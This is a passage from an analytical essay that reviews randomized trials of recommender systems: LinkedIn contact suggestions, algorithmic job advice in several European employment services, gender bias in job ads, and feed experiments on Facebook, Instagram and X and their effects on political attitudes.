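A platform like IBJ could run a simpler version, because it already recommends partners by algorithm and records engagements. If 12 per cent of members become engaged, a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to detect a 10 per cent relative increase, and IBJ's data cover more than 100,000 members of each sex. The result would apply to people who pay a consultant to help them marry. The two groups would also still compete for the same partners unless IBJ randomised by region.

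## Careers: job recommendations, professional networks and advertisements

People who find a job tend to stay on LinkedIn, the largest professional social network, and add the new employer to their profiles, whereas people who find a partner usually leave the dating app. LinkedIn can therefore connect a change in one of its algorithms with job moves a year or more later.

### Which contacts lead to jobs

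LinkedIn suggests new contacts in its "People You May Know" list. As on a dating app, both people must agree to connect, so the algorithm predicts whether the user will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will interact afterwards. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* reports that LinkedIn's engineers had been adjusting this algorithm when Sinan Aral of MIT and his colleagues realised that the adjustments could settle an old question in sociology.

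In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or "weak ties", help people find work more than close friends do, because close friends mostly hear about vacancies the job seeker already knows about. Later studies of millions of Facebook users seemed to contradict him, since people more often followed close friends into a job. But those studies couldn't separate the effect of a friendship from that of ability, effort or sociability, which influence both whom people know and where they work.

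LinkedIn randomly assigned users to different versions of its algorithm for suggesting contacts. Some versions led people to add more weak ties, and others led them to add fewer. A test in 2015 covered over 4 million users, who made 19 million new connections, and several tests in 2019 covered more than 16 million users, who made about 2 billion. Aral's team used the random assignment as an instrument, like the random invitation to try a new dating ranking. The tests changed only the suggested contacts, not job recommendations or job search.

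The team measured the strength of a tie partly by how much two people's networks overlapped before they connected. If M is the number of mutual contacts, and D₁ and D₂ are the two people's total numbers of contacts, then

tie strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

Two people with 200 and 300 contacts, ten of them mutual, have a tie strength of 10/488, or about 0.02. The team also counted how many messages the two exchanged after connecting.

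The team counted job moves in which a person followed a contact to an employer. Suppose Priya connects with Mark in March 2015, while he works for a hospital group, and joins the same group in June 2016. Her move counts because, at least a year before she joined, they had connected and he had reported working there.

The raw data agreed with the Facebook studies, but the random variation showed the opposite. The chance of such a move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten and then fell, probably because someone with no mutual contacts often works in an unrelated field, while someone with fifty knows little that the user doesn't. Contacts who rarely exchanged messages with the user led to more moves than those who did so often. The chance was well under 1 per cent for any one new contact.

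The definition doesn't require Mark to have helped. If the algorithm connects Priya with people at an employer she was going to join anyway, the count rises even though the connection didn't affect her career. Such coincidences should be most common between people with many mutual contacts, who tend to work in the same field, so they don't easily explain why connections between such people led to fewer moves. However, many of these people may already share an employer, in which case neither can follow the other there.

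Counting job applications avoids both problems. In the 2019 tests, people who gained more weak ties applied for more jobs on LinkedIn over the next three months, particularly in industries that rely heavily on software. Those tests were too recent for the team to compare job moves by industry.

Few experiments link a change in a ranking algorithm to an outcome as important as where someone works. This one could because LinkedIn had already randomised tens of millions of people and its users publish their job histories with dates. It gives strong evidence that suggested contacts affect how many jobs people apply for, and somewhat weaker evidence that they affect which employer people join. It doesn't show that anyone's career improved, since the measure of job moves ignores pay and seniority. Two of the five researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees with a significant financial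 interest in its owner, Microsoft.

### Recommending occupations, vacancies and employers

Public employment services, the government agencies that help unemployed people find work, have run trials in which an algorithm recommends jobs. In these trials, the agencies measure employment as well as clicks.

The British trials began in 2019 with a small study of roughly 150 people in each group. Job seekers received suggestions for related occupations, based on common career changes and similar skills, and the number of job interviews rose by 44 per cent. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, the estimated effect on finding a job was negative but far too imprecise to support a conclusion. Interviews may be a poor proxy for finding a job here, because people who apply outside their usual occupation could be less likely to turn an interview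 into an offer.

Belot, Kircher and Muller therefore measured employment in a second trial, reported in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (2022). They worked with a private contractor that helped people in Greater Manchester, most of whom had been out of work for more than a year. When a user chose an occupation to search for, the contractor's website suggested up to ten others. It also offered 18 occupations that require no qualifications. Treated users' searches covered nearly four times as many occupations as those of other users.

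Among the 800 people who searched on the site at least once, treatment raised the share who had found a job lasting six months or more by 3 to 5 percentage points; in the control group, that share was 16 per cent after ten months. Treatment also raised the share who had earned at least £3,415 by about 3 points, from 8 per cent after nine months. Both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and neither is significant when the analysis includes the roughly 600 people who registered but never searched there. To detect a rise from 16 to 21 per cent reliably, a trial needs about 900 people per group, and this one had 502 and 298. In a trial this small, only large estimates reach significance, so the true effects are probably smaller than the estimates.

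In a much larger trial, reported in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) recommended individual vacancies to users of Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which carries almost every vacancy in the country. The recommender they built learns from a month of clicks to describe each user and each vacancy with 128 numbers. To score a vacancy for a user, it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. With only two numbers, a user described by (2, 1) would score 6 with a vacancy described by (3, 0) and 4 with one described by (1, 2), so the first vacancy would rank higher. In effect, the system recommends jobs that attracted people with similar clicks.

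The researchers randomly selected half of 1.9 million users to see recommendations and half of 605,000 vacancies to be eligible for recommendation. Users who saw recommendations applied 31 per cent more often to the recommended vacancies that the site displayed, but their total number of applications did not clearly change. Among the roughly 245,000 users with employment records, seeing recommendations raised the share who found work by 0.4 percentage points, from 60.5 per cent. The margin of error is about as large as the estimate, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero.

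The trial also shows why a large effect on one job can mean a small effect on employment. Displaying a vacancy to someone raised their chance of working for that employer by 10 per cent, but often they would otherwise have taken another job that the system had chosen for them and not displayed. The chance of working for any of the chosen employers, displayed or not, rose by only 2 per cent. Le Barbanchon and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by 3.1 per cent if the additional applications had succeeded as often as the ones people would have sent anyway.

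The French employment service emailed job seekers the names of employers that were likely to hire, including some that had not advertised a job. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) randomised 800,297 job seekers, of whom about 500,000 received the emails. An algorithm predicted hiring from past records and spread its recommendations over about 40,000 workplaces to avoid sending everyone to the same few.

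Most people did not act on the emails. In a survey, people reported applying to about 7.3 per cent of the employers recommended to them, and the researchers infer that the figure would have been 6.2 per cent without the emails. The share who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points, from 15.4 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9 times in 100. The share who found a job of any kind rose by 0.08 points, well within the margin of error.

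The recommendations were good. About one in 143 applications to the recommended employers led to a job, compared with one in 386 for a typical employer on the service's list. But each recommendation had so little effect that the service had to make about 13,600 of them for each additional match between a job seeker and a recommended employer. Behaghel and colleagues suggest repeating the emails or asking caseworkers to pass the recommendations on.

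Better information doesn't always help. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics (2022) describes another French trial, of a website that gave job seekers tailored advice, which found no effect on how long or how widely they searched or whether they found work. But in a later trial, Belot and others sent suggestions to people looking for work in occupations with poor prospects. After 18 months, employment, working hours and income were all 5 to 6 per cent higher among the unemployed people in the weakest job markets. An effect still present after 18 months matters more than a slightly earlier first job, and it fits the idea that advice helps most when a person's own plan was going badly.

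### When one person's job is another's loss

Job seekers compete for vacancies much as dating-app users compete for partners, so advice can raise employment in a trial's treated group without creating any more jobs. Economists call this form of interference "displacement".

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured displacement in a French programme in which human counsellors, not an algorithm, helped graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of graduates to be offered the programme (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose which graduates in each area would receive the offer. They could therefore compare graduates who were not offered the programme in a treated area with graduates in areas that had no programme.

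After eight months, graduates who had been offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who had not. But those without the offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the programme. If both estimates are right, the offer left people only about 0.4 points better off than if the programme had never come to their area. The 2.1-point estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so displacement could have been much smaller or larger. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises trials of social programmes, reports that the benefit had disappeared after twelve months.

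Algorithms can also cause a different kind of displacement by giving similar people the same advice. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) studied all 92,098 people in Denmark who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. These people had to visit the state job website weekly. One group saw up to three alternative occupations that had often suited people with a similar background, a second saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, a third saw both, and the control group saw general tips. The share of people who received the advice was zero in ten of the country's 98 municipalities, about 60 per cent in 44, and about 90 per cent in the other 44.

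The occupational suggestions raised the share of applications that went to recommended occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5 per cent. Over the following year, either kind of information on its own raised working hours and earnings by about 8.5 to 9.5 per cent where fewer than half of the other people nearby had received advice, but the gain vanished where more than three quarters had. Other recipients of advice lost out, having begun to apply for the same kinds of job. The control group did no worse in these areas and perhaps slightly better, probably because it faced less competition for the jobs that recipients had stopped pursuing.

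An ordinary trial in Denmark could have misled researchers in either of two ways. If the website had advised a tenth of job seekers, the researchers would have found a large benefit and might have recommended the advice for everybody, but it would have stopped working once everybody received it. If the website had advised nine tenths, the researchers would have found no benefit and might have abandoned advice that could help if only a minority received it.

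The size of the Danish effect is hard to accept, though. A shift of less than one application in a hundred seems too small to raise earnings by 9 per cent, even if the advice also changed which jobs people chose within an occupation. The estimate also depends on areas with an unusual mix of neighbouring municipalities. Every treated person lived in a municipality where about 60 or 90 per cent of job seekers received advice, so the average share for the surrounding area could fall below half only if a neighbouring municipality was one of the ten where nobody received it. Altmann and colleagues checked that job seekers in such areas had not fared differently the year before, which makes a coincidence less likely. The finding that people benefit less as more of them receive the same advice is more believable than the size of the effect.

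The Swedish trial found almost no displacement. Competition from treated users reduced the effect on employment with the chosen employers, roughly 2 percentage points, by only about 0.05 points. Its recommender should cause less displacement than the Danish one because it suggested particular vacancies instead of whole occupations, gave each user a personal list, and left out vacancies that had already attracted more than 200 clicks in a month. But the trial treated half the users throughout the country, so it couldn't compare places with few and many treated job seekers, as the Danish trial did. Its comparison of local markets with and without recommendations covered employers and vacancies, and might have missed a modest effect.

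The four trials compare as follows:

| Trial | People | Recommendation | Effect on search | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belot and colleagues, Britain | 800 who used the site | Occupations | Searches covered nearly four times as many occupations | Stable jobs up 3–5 points, uncertain |
| Le Barbanchon and colleagues, Sweden | 1.9 million, about 245,000 with job records | Vacancies | Applications to displayed vacancies up 31%, no clear change in total | Up 0.4 points |
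| Behaghel and colleagues, France | 800,297 | Employers | Applications to recommended employers up about 1 point | Short-term jobs up 0.14 points, no clear change overall |
| Altmann and colleagues, Denmark | 92,098 | Occupations, vacancy numbers or both | Share of applications to recommended occupations up 0.6 points | Earnings up 8.5–9.5% where few received advice, no gain where most did |

The largest estimates come from the smallest trial and from a small part of Denmark, while the two largest trials found effects of 1 per cent or less. My best guess is that a recommender used by a whole country would improve the chance of finding work by about 1 per cent. That would still be worthwhile, since an email or a box on a website costs almost nothing per person, whereas the French counsellors' employers could earn up to €2,100 for each graduate they placed.

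### Who sees which jobs

An algorithm can also affect careers by showing some jobs to one group more than another. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and set it to reach men and women equally. It reached over 20 per cent more men than women, even though women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it. This happened because many advertisers want to reach young women, so showing them an advertisement costs more, and a system that buys the cheapest views reaches more men.

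Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn audited four Chinese job boards in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2024). They created pairs of fictitious job seekers who differed only in gender and compared the jobs that the boards recommended. Where the lists differed, the jobs recommended only to the woman had somewhat lower advertised wages and required less experience. The difference in wording was larger, and the ads shown only to the women contained much more stereotypically feminine language. Zhang and Kuhn traced the differences mainly to algorithms that used the declared gender directly, not to the behaviour of users or recruiters.

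These are strong studies of what people see. In the audit, the profiles differed only in gender, so gender must have caused any systematic difference in the recommendations. But the audit's job seekers were fictitious and had no careers to follow, and Lambrecht and Tucker recorded clicks but not whether anyone got a job. To estimate how exposure affects careers, a researcher would need to know how often an additional view leads to an application and how often that application succeeds.

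If a woman received 100 fewer recommendations a year for a certain type of employer, and each had the same effect as one in the French trial, her chance of being hired by such an employer would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Among a million such women, that would mean over 7,000 fewer hires a year by these employers, though many of the women would find other work. Whether the loss mattered would depend on how much worse that work was. This estimate is rough, because the trial's recommendations went to registered job seekers and named employers that were likely to hire them.

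Unequal exposure can be unfair even if it changes nobody's job. Testing whether a platform discriminates requires an audit, while testing whether it widens the pay gap requires a trial or a natural experiment with earnings data.

### Interviews by AI and the choice of a degree

Some employers now use AI systems to interview applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still in the job after 30 days. Because the last two figures are almost the same, the additional recruits did not leave noticeably faster than the others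 in that time.

A month is long enough to show that most people hired through the interviews didn't quit at once, but too short to show an effect on their careers. If the company had a fixed number of places, some of the additional offers might otherwise have gone to applicants whom a human interviewed.

Advice on what to study could have larger effects, because a degree is harder to change than a job, but those effects would take much longer to appear. Suppose an assistant raises the share of school-leavers who choose engineering from 10 to 11 per cent. A trial with about 15,000 people per group could detect that within months from university admission records. Suppose also that engineers earn 30 per cent more than they would have with another degree. Since only one student in a hundred switched, average earnings would rise by 0.3 per cent. If the standard deviation of earnings is half the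 average, that rise is 0.006 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 436,000 people per group and perhaps ten years to detect it.

Researchers could shorten the wait with a surrogate index based on enrolment, grades and graduation. But the index would rely on earlier graduates, and an engineering degree may be worth less to somebody who chose it on an assistant's suggestion than to somebody who had always wanted it. The Danish result also suggests that if an assistant gave most school-leavers in a country the same advice, they might compete for the same courses and jobs.

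### What official records make possible

These trials provide better evidence about outcomes than most research on algorithms, mainly because they use official records. Denmark's statistical office holds data on everyone's employment, hours and earnings, so Altmann and colleagues could follow their participants for a year, including those who lost touch or ignored the website. The researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory of their earnings, and they could also use records of people from the year before as a check.

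Such records show that someone became a care worker, but not whether she had hoped to be a nurse. French hiring records also left out unsuccessful applications, so Behaghel and colleagues needed a survey to study those. The law can also limit how records are used. In Sweden, the researchers had permission to link clicks with employment records for the evaluation, but the employment service could not use the linked data to run the recommender. The recommender was therefore trained on clicks, even though the state had records of the jobs people got.

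Researchers who study how a feed affects people's beliefs about immigration, or their warmth towards the other political party, have to survey them repeatedly because no official register records these attitudes. The people who stop answering may be those whom the feed affected most. Even at $5 a reply, surveying as many people as took part in the French trial just once would cost about $4 million.

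## Feeds and political beliefs

Surveys of beliefs are expensive, but a platform can recruit its own users as participants and change their feeds directly. Meta did both on Facebook and Instagram for university researchers around the 2020 American presidential election. Their trials are the largest on feeds and political beliefs, and most found no effect on attitudes. Other researchers have since run smaller trials without the platforms' help, mainly on X, and some found effects.

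Most of the trials measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, about the average in a large American trial in 2024.

### The trials with Meta

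Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side of the project. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta said it had no authority to restrict the findings, though it was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts at the top. The trial lasted three months and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary of the results by the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes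 did not detectably change.

In another three-month trial, with a similar number of Facebook users, the researchers removed all reshared posts, meaning those passed on from another account. People without reshares saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their opinions stayed the same. In a further three-month trial, again with about 23,000 users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

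Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and over 15,000 Instagram users, and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Deactivation hardly changed polarization. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In an earlier trial, four weeks away from Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarization, mainly by bringing people's policy views closer together rather than by making them feel warmer towards the other party.

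In another study from the project, published in July 2026, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught spreading falsehoods at least twice. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu explains that nearly 16,000 people took part, half of whom had these posts removed for three months. Exposure to the sources fell by about 70 per cent, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed. Rizoiu calls the study good science but the change to people's feeds modest, because a Facebook user lost only about three of the 250 posts viewed each day. The sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social posts that the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users saw from pages and groups. The trial also found no effect among heavy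 consumers of these sources, though those estimates are less precise.

These trials were large enough for their null results to be informative. With 23,000 people split evenly into two groups, a trial can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 SD, or a little under 0.03 SD if it uses good measurements of people's earlier attitudes. Three months of altered feeds therefore probably didn't move average attitudes by as much as 0.1 SD, but the trials could easily have missed an effect of 0.02 SD.

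### A comparison feed that changed during the trial

Meta altered one of the two feeds compared in the chronological trial while the trial was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. Bagchi's team estimates, from data on views of news links, that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day, 3 November. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the fall affected a little over half of it.

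Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained a 40.9 per cent smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of that gap the emergency changes could explain. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was about 59. If the changes reduced the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent for 51 of the trial's 91 days, it would otherwise have been about 68, a gap of about 32 per cent. If they reduced it throughout the trial, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that Facebook's usual algorithm also showed less of it than a chronological feed would have, but by a smaller margin than the trial found.

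Courthouse News reports that the original team published a response alongside the letter. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have changed the results. This is a reasonable defence, because the trial did measure the effect of replacing the feed that Facebook was running at the time. But readers can't assume that the result applies to Facebook in an ordinary month.

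The objection also applies to the null results on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed less divisive than usual, replacing it would have had less effect on polarization than replacing the normal feed. The other three-month trials had the same problem, since their comparison groups also used the altered algorithm. Outsiders can't estimate the size of the error, because Meta has not disclosed exactly when it made most of the changes or what effects they had.

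### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Meta trials already had an algorithmic feed when the researchers changed it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also included people who were not using one. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. At the start of the trial, 76 per cent of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

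The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to keep to one feed for about seven weeks that summer. The researchers assigned each person's feed at random, regardless of which one they had used before. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the final one. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who had begun on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who had begun on the algorithmic one.

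Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02 SD, well within the margin of error. Three of the opinions behind the index show the pattern, in per cent:

| Opinion | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
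|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Two groups can have the same effect even if only one result is significant, because the other estimate may be less precise. Here the second group was three times as large and its estimate was more precise. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by 0.12 SD. The actual result differs from that by about 0.14 SD, nearly three times the combined standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

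Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarization. The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off did little because people kept following accounts they had found through it, and so still saw those accounts' posts. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6 per cent of the chronological ones. The algorithm also showed more posts by political activists (27.3 against 21.5 per cent) and far fewer by news organisations (11.3 against 26.7 per cent).

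In the trial, 11.7 per cent of the people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If those who switched had then gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on whom people followed.

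The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The figures on conservative accounts come from 556 people, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about ten people. The result about later chronological feeds comes from even fewer people.

New followers can't account for the whole change in opinions either. If only the additional 3.7 per cent who followed a conservative account had changed their opinions, each would have had to move by more than 3 standard deviations. Much of the effect probably came directly from posts the algorithm showed, or from people who already followed conservative accounts and added more. The followed accounts better explain why opinions might stay changed than why they changed in the first place.

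### Lasting effects or different users

The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the trial, instead of switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those two groups may respond differently.

Because the algorithm was the default, people on the chronological feed had deliberately avoided it. They were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college degree (63 against 56 per cent), and more of them used X for serious news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Someone who avoids the algorithm may react strongly when it is switched on, while someone who never changes the default may pay little attention to politics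 in either feed. Switching the algorithm off would then have no effect on the second person, even if it had never influenced them.

The opinion data in the table suggest that the algorithm's effects persist. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. If the algorithm had never affected its regular users, this similarity would be a coincidence, which is possible because the two groups had different backgrounds.

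But such a quick rise is hard to reconcile with an effect that persists. In the earlier model of a weekly push and a weekly loss, an effect that reaches 90 per cent of its ceiling in seven weeks also shrinks by 90 per cent within seven weeks once the push stops. People who switched the algorithm off should therefore have moved most of the way back, but they did not. Either something kept pushing them, perhaps the accounts they followed, or the two groups were different kinds of people.

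Researchers could settle this with a further trial that switches the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed and then off again. They could also randomly assign feeds to new users on the day they join. Until then, the experiment is strong evidence that X's algorithm changed some people's opinions in 2023 and weaker evidence that those changes last. It also provides little evidence about other platforms, because the effect depends on which posts an algorithm promotes.

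### Reordering hostile posts

Algorithmic and chronological feeds differ in many ways, and the effects of those differences may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved only one kind of post. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feed on X as it loaded, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation.

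A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the intervention, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The researchers ran two trials side by side in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. Both lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. In the first trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. The treated group then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did. In the second, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts, and the treated group's ratings were 2.5 degrees colder than the control group's. Each result is only just significant, with confidence intervals from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees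 and from −4.79 to −0.17, but both are in the predicted direction.

The two effects were about equally large, although the first trial reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the second increased it by 23 per cent. The added posts may have been more provocative than the ones people usually saw, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

The final survey was the day after the trials ended, so the results cannot show whether the change in warmth lasted even a week. The effects on mood seem to have been brief. While people were using X, the changes to the feed shifted their anger and sadness by about four to five points on a 100-point scale, but the final survey showed no clear difference in the emotions they remembered feeling.

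### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for longer and on more platforms. Their extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

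One ranking promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes, such as a post by a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. A fourth replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

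Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.024. The gap between the two thermometer ratings shrank by 1.5 degrees, although that result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Considered separately, only the ranking that also demoted insults and outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) had significant effects. The trial was too small to show that these two worked better than the others. Users shown these rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

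American affective polarization has long been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the team concludes that the rankings' 1.5-degree effect reversed roughly two and a half years of that rise. The comparison is correct but makes the effect sound large, since 1.5 degrees is less than 4 per cent of the average gap between the parties.

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. Treated and control participants answered the follow-up surveys at similar rates, which makes it less likely that dropout biased the comparison, but the result may not apply to the kind of person who dropped out. The extension also left phone feeds unchanged and worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined.

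The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform would get larger effects than the trial did by adopting such a ranking. The change would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians might write differently to succeed under the new rules. This is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it. Writers might also learn to imitate the style the ranking rewards without becoming less hostile.

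### Did longer exposure have larger effects?

The trials lasted from a week to several months:

| Trial | Time with the changed feed | Affective polarization | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | About 7 weeks | No clear change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
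| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | About 7 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Meta trials of altered feeds | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Stray and colleagues | About 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Down 0.027 SD | Not reported |

Longer trials did not find larger effects, and the shortest trial found the largest effect on affective polarization. This doesn't show that effects fade, because the trials differed in much more than length. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent political posts. They had X open on a computer for an average of 44 minutes a day, about five times as long as participants in the longer trial spent on three platforms.

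To find out whether an effect grows, researchers have to measure it several times within one trial. Stray and colleagues surveyed people just before the election in November and again in January, but their published estimate combines the two surveys. They suspect the effect had levelled off by then, because users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Yet in their announcement they call the effects "permanent, and potentially compounding". An effect that has levelled off in each person could still grow across a platform if people influence one another, but a trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't measure that.

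### Why opinions on issues move more than party loyalty

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. Many people have supported the same party for decades, as have their families and friends. By contrast, prosecutors were still bringing new charges against Trump in the summer of 2023, so many participants may not yet have had a firm opinion about the investigations, which would make it easier for a few weeks of posts from one side to influence them.

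A feed's effect also depends on the kind of post it shows. X's algorithm showed people more conservative arguments and fewer news reports, which is more likely to affect their views on Ukraine than their feelings about neighbours who vote differently. Those feelings did change within a week when Piccardi and colleagues altered the amount of hostility in the feed.

The results on party feeling may also conflict less than they seem to. In the X experiment, the margin of error for the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization was about 0.035 SD when people switched the algorithm on. The five alternative rankings together had an effect of 0.027 SD, which would have fallen within that margin. Feeds may therefore have a slight effect on party feeling that most trials are too small to detect. People whose opinions on several issues have shifted may also change their party loyalty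 years later, which a trial of a few months couldn't show.

### What switching off an algorithm leaves in place

Suppose years of an algorithmic feed have shifted Paul's opinions by 0.30 SD, and the effect has levelled off. In the model of a weekly push and a weekly loss, a push of 0.03 SD a week with a persistence of 0.9 could produce this shift. Suppose also that two thirds of the push now comes from accounts Paul follows and would still see on a chronological feed. Switching off the algorithm then removes only 0.01 SD of the weekly push, which lowers the ceiling from 0.30 to 0.20 SD. After seven weeks, the shift has shrunk to about 0.25 SD.

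A trial with many people like Paul would find an effect of 0.05 SD, a sixth of the algorithm's past effect on them. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected even in the larger comparison in the X experiment. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much of an algorithm's past effect such a trial could miss.

Other people's feeds also stay the same in such a trial. If Paul switches to a chronological feed, his friends still repost what the algorithm shows them, and politicians still write posts they expect the algorithm to promote. Allcott and colleagues' deactivation trial had a similar limit, because people who left Facebook for six weeks could still talk to friends who hadn't.

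The Meta and X switch-off trials suggest that if a law required platforms to offer a chronological feed, people who chose it would hold much the same political opinions a few months later. To estimate the effect of years of exposure to an algorithm, researchers would instead need a holdout group that had been kept off it since its launch.

When Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random set of users on the chronological one, a group that eventually included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group to measure which politicians the algorithm promoted. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study compared what users with each type of feed could see on Twitter but did not survey their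 political beliefs.

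## Assistants: what records of use can and cannot show

Assistants leave a fuller record of what people are trying to decide than feeds do. The companies that run them can count how often people ask for advice about a marriage or a job, and read what the assistant wrote back. It is much harder to tell from these records whether the advice changed anything.

### How companies study conversations without reading them

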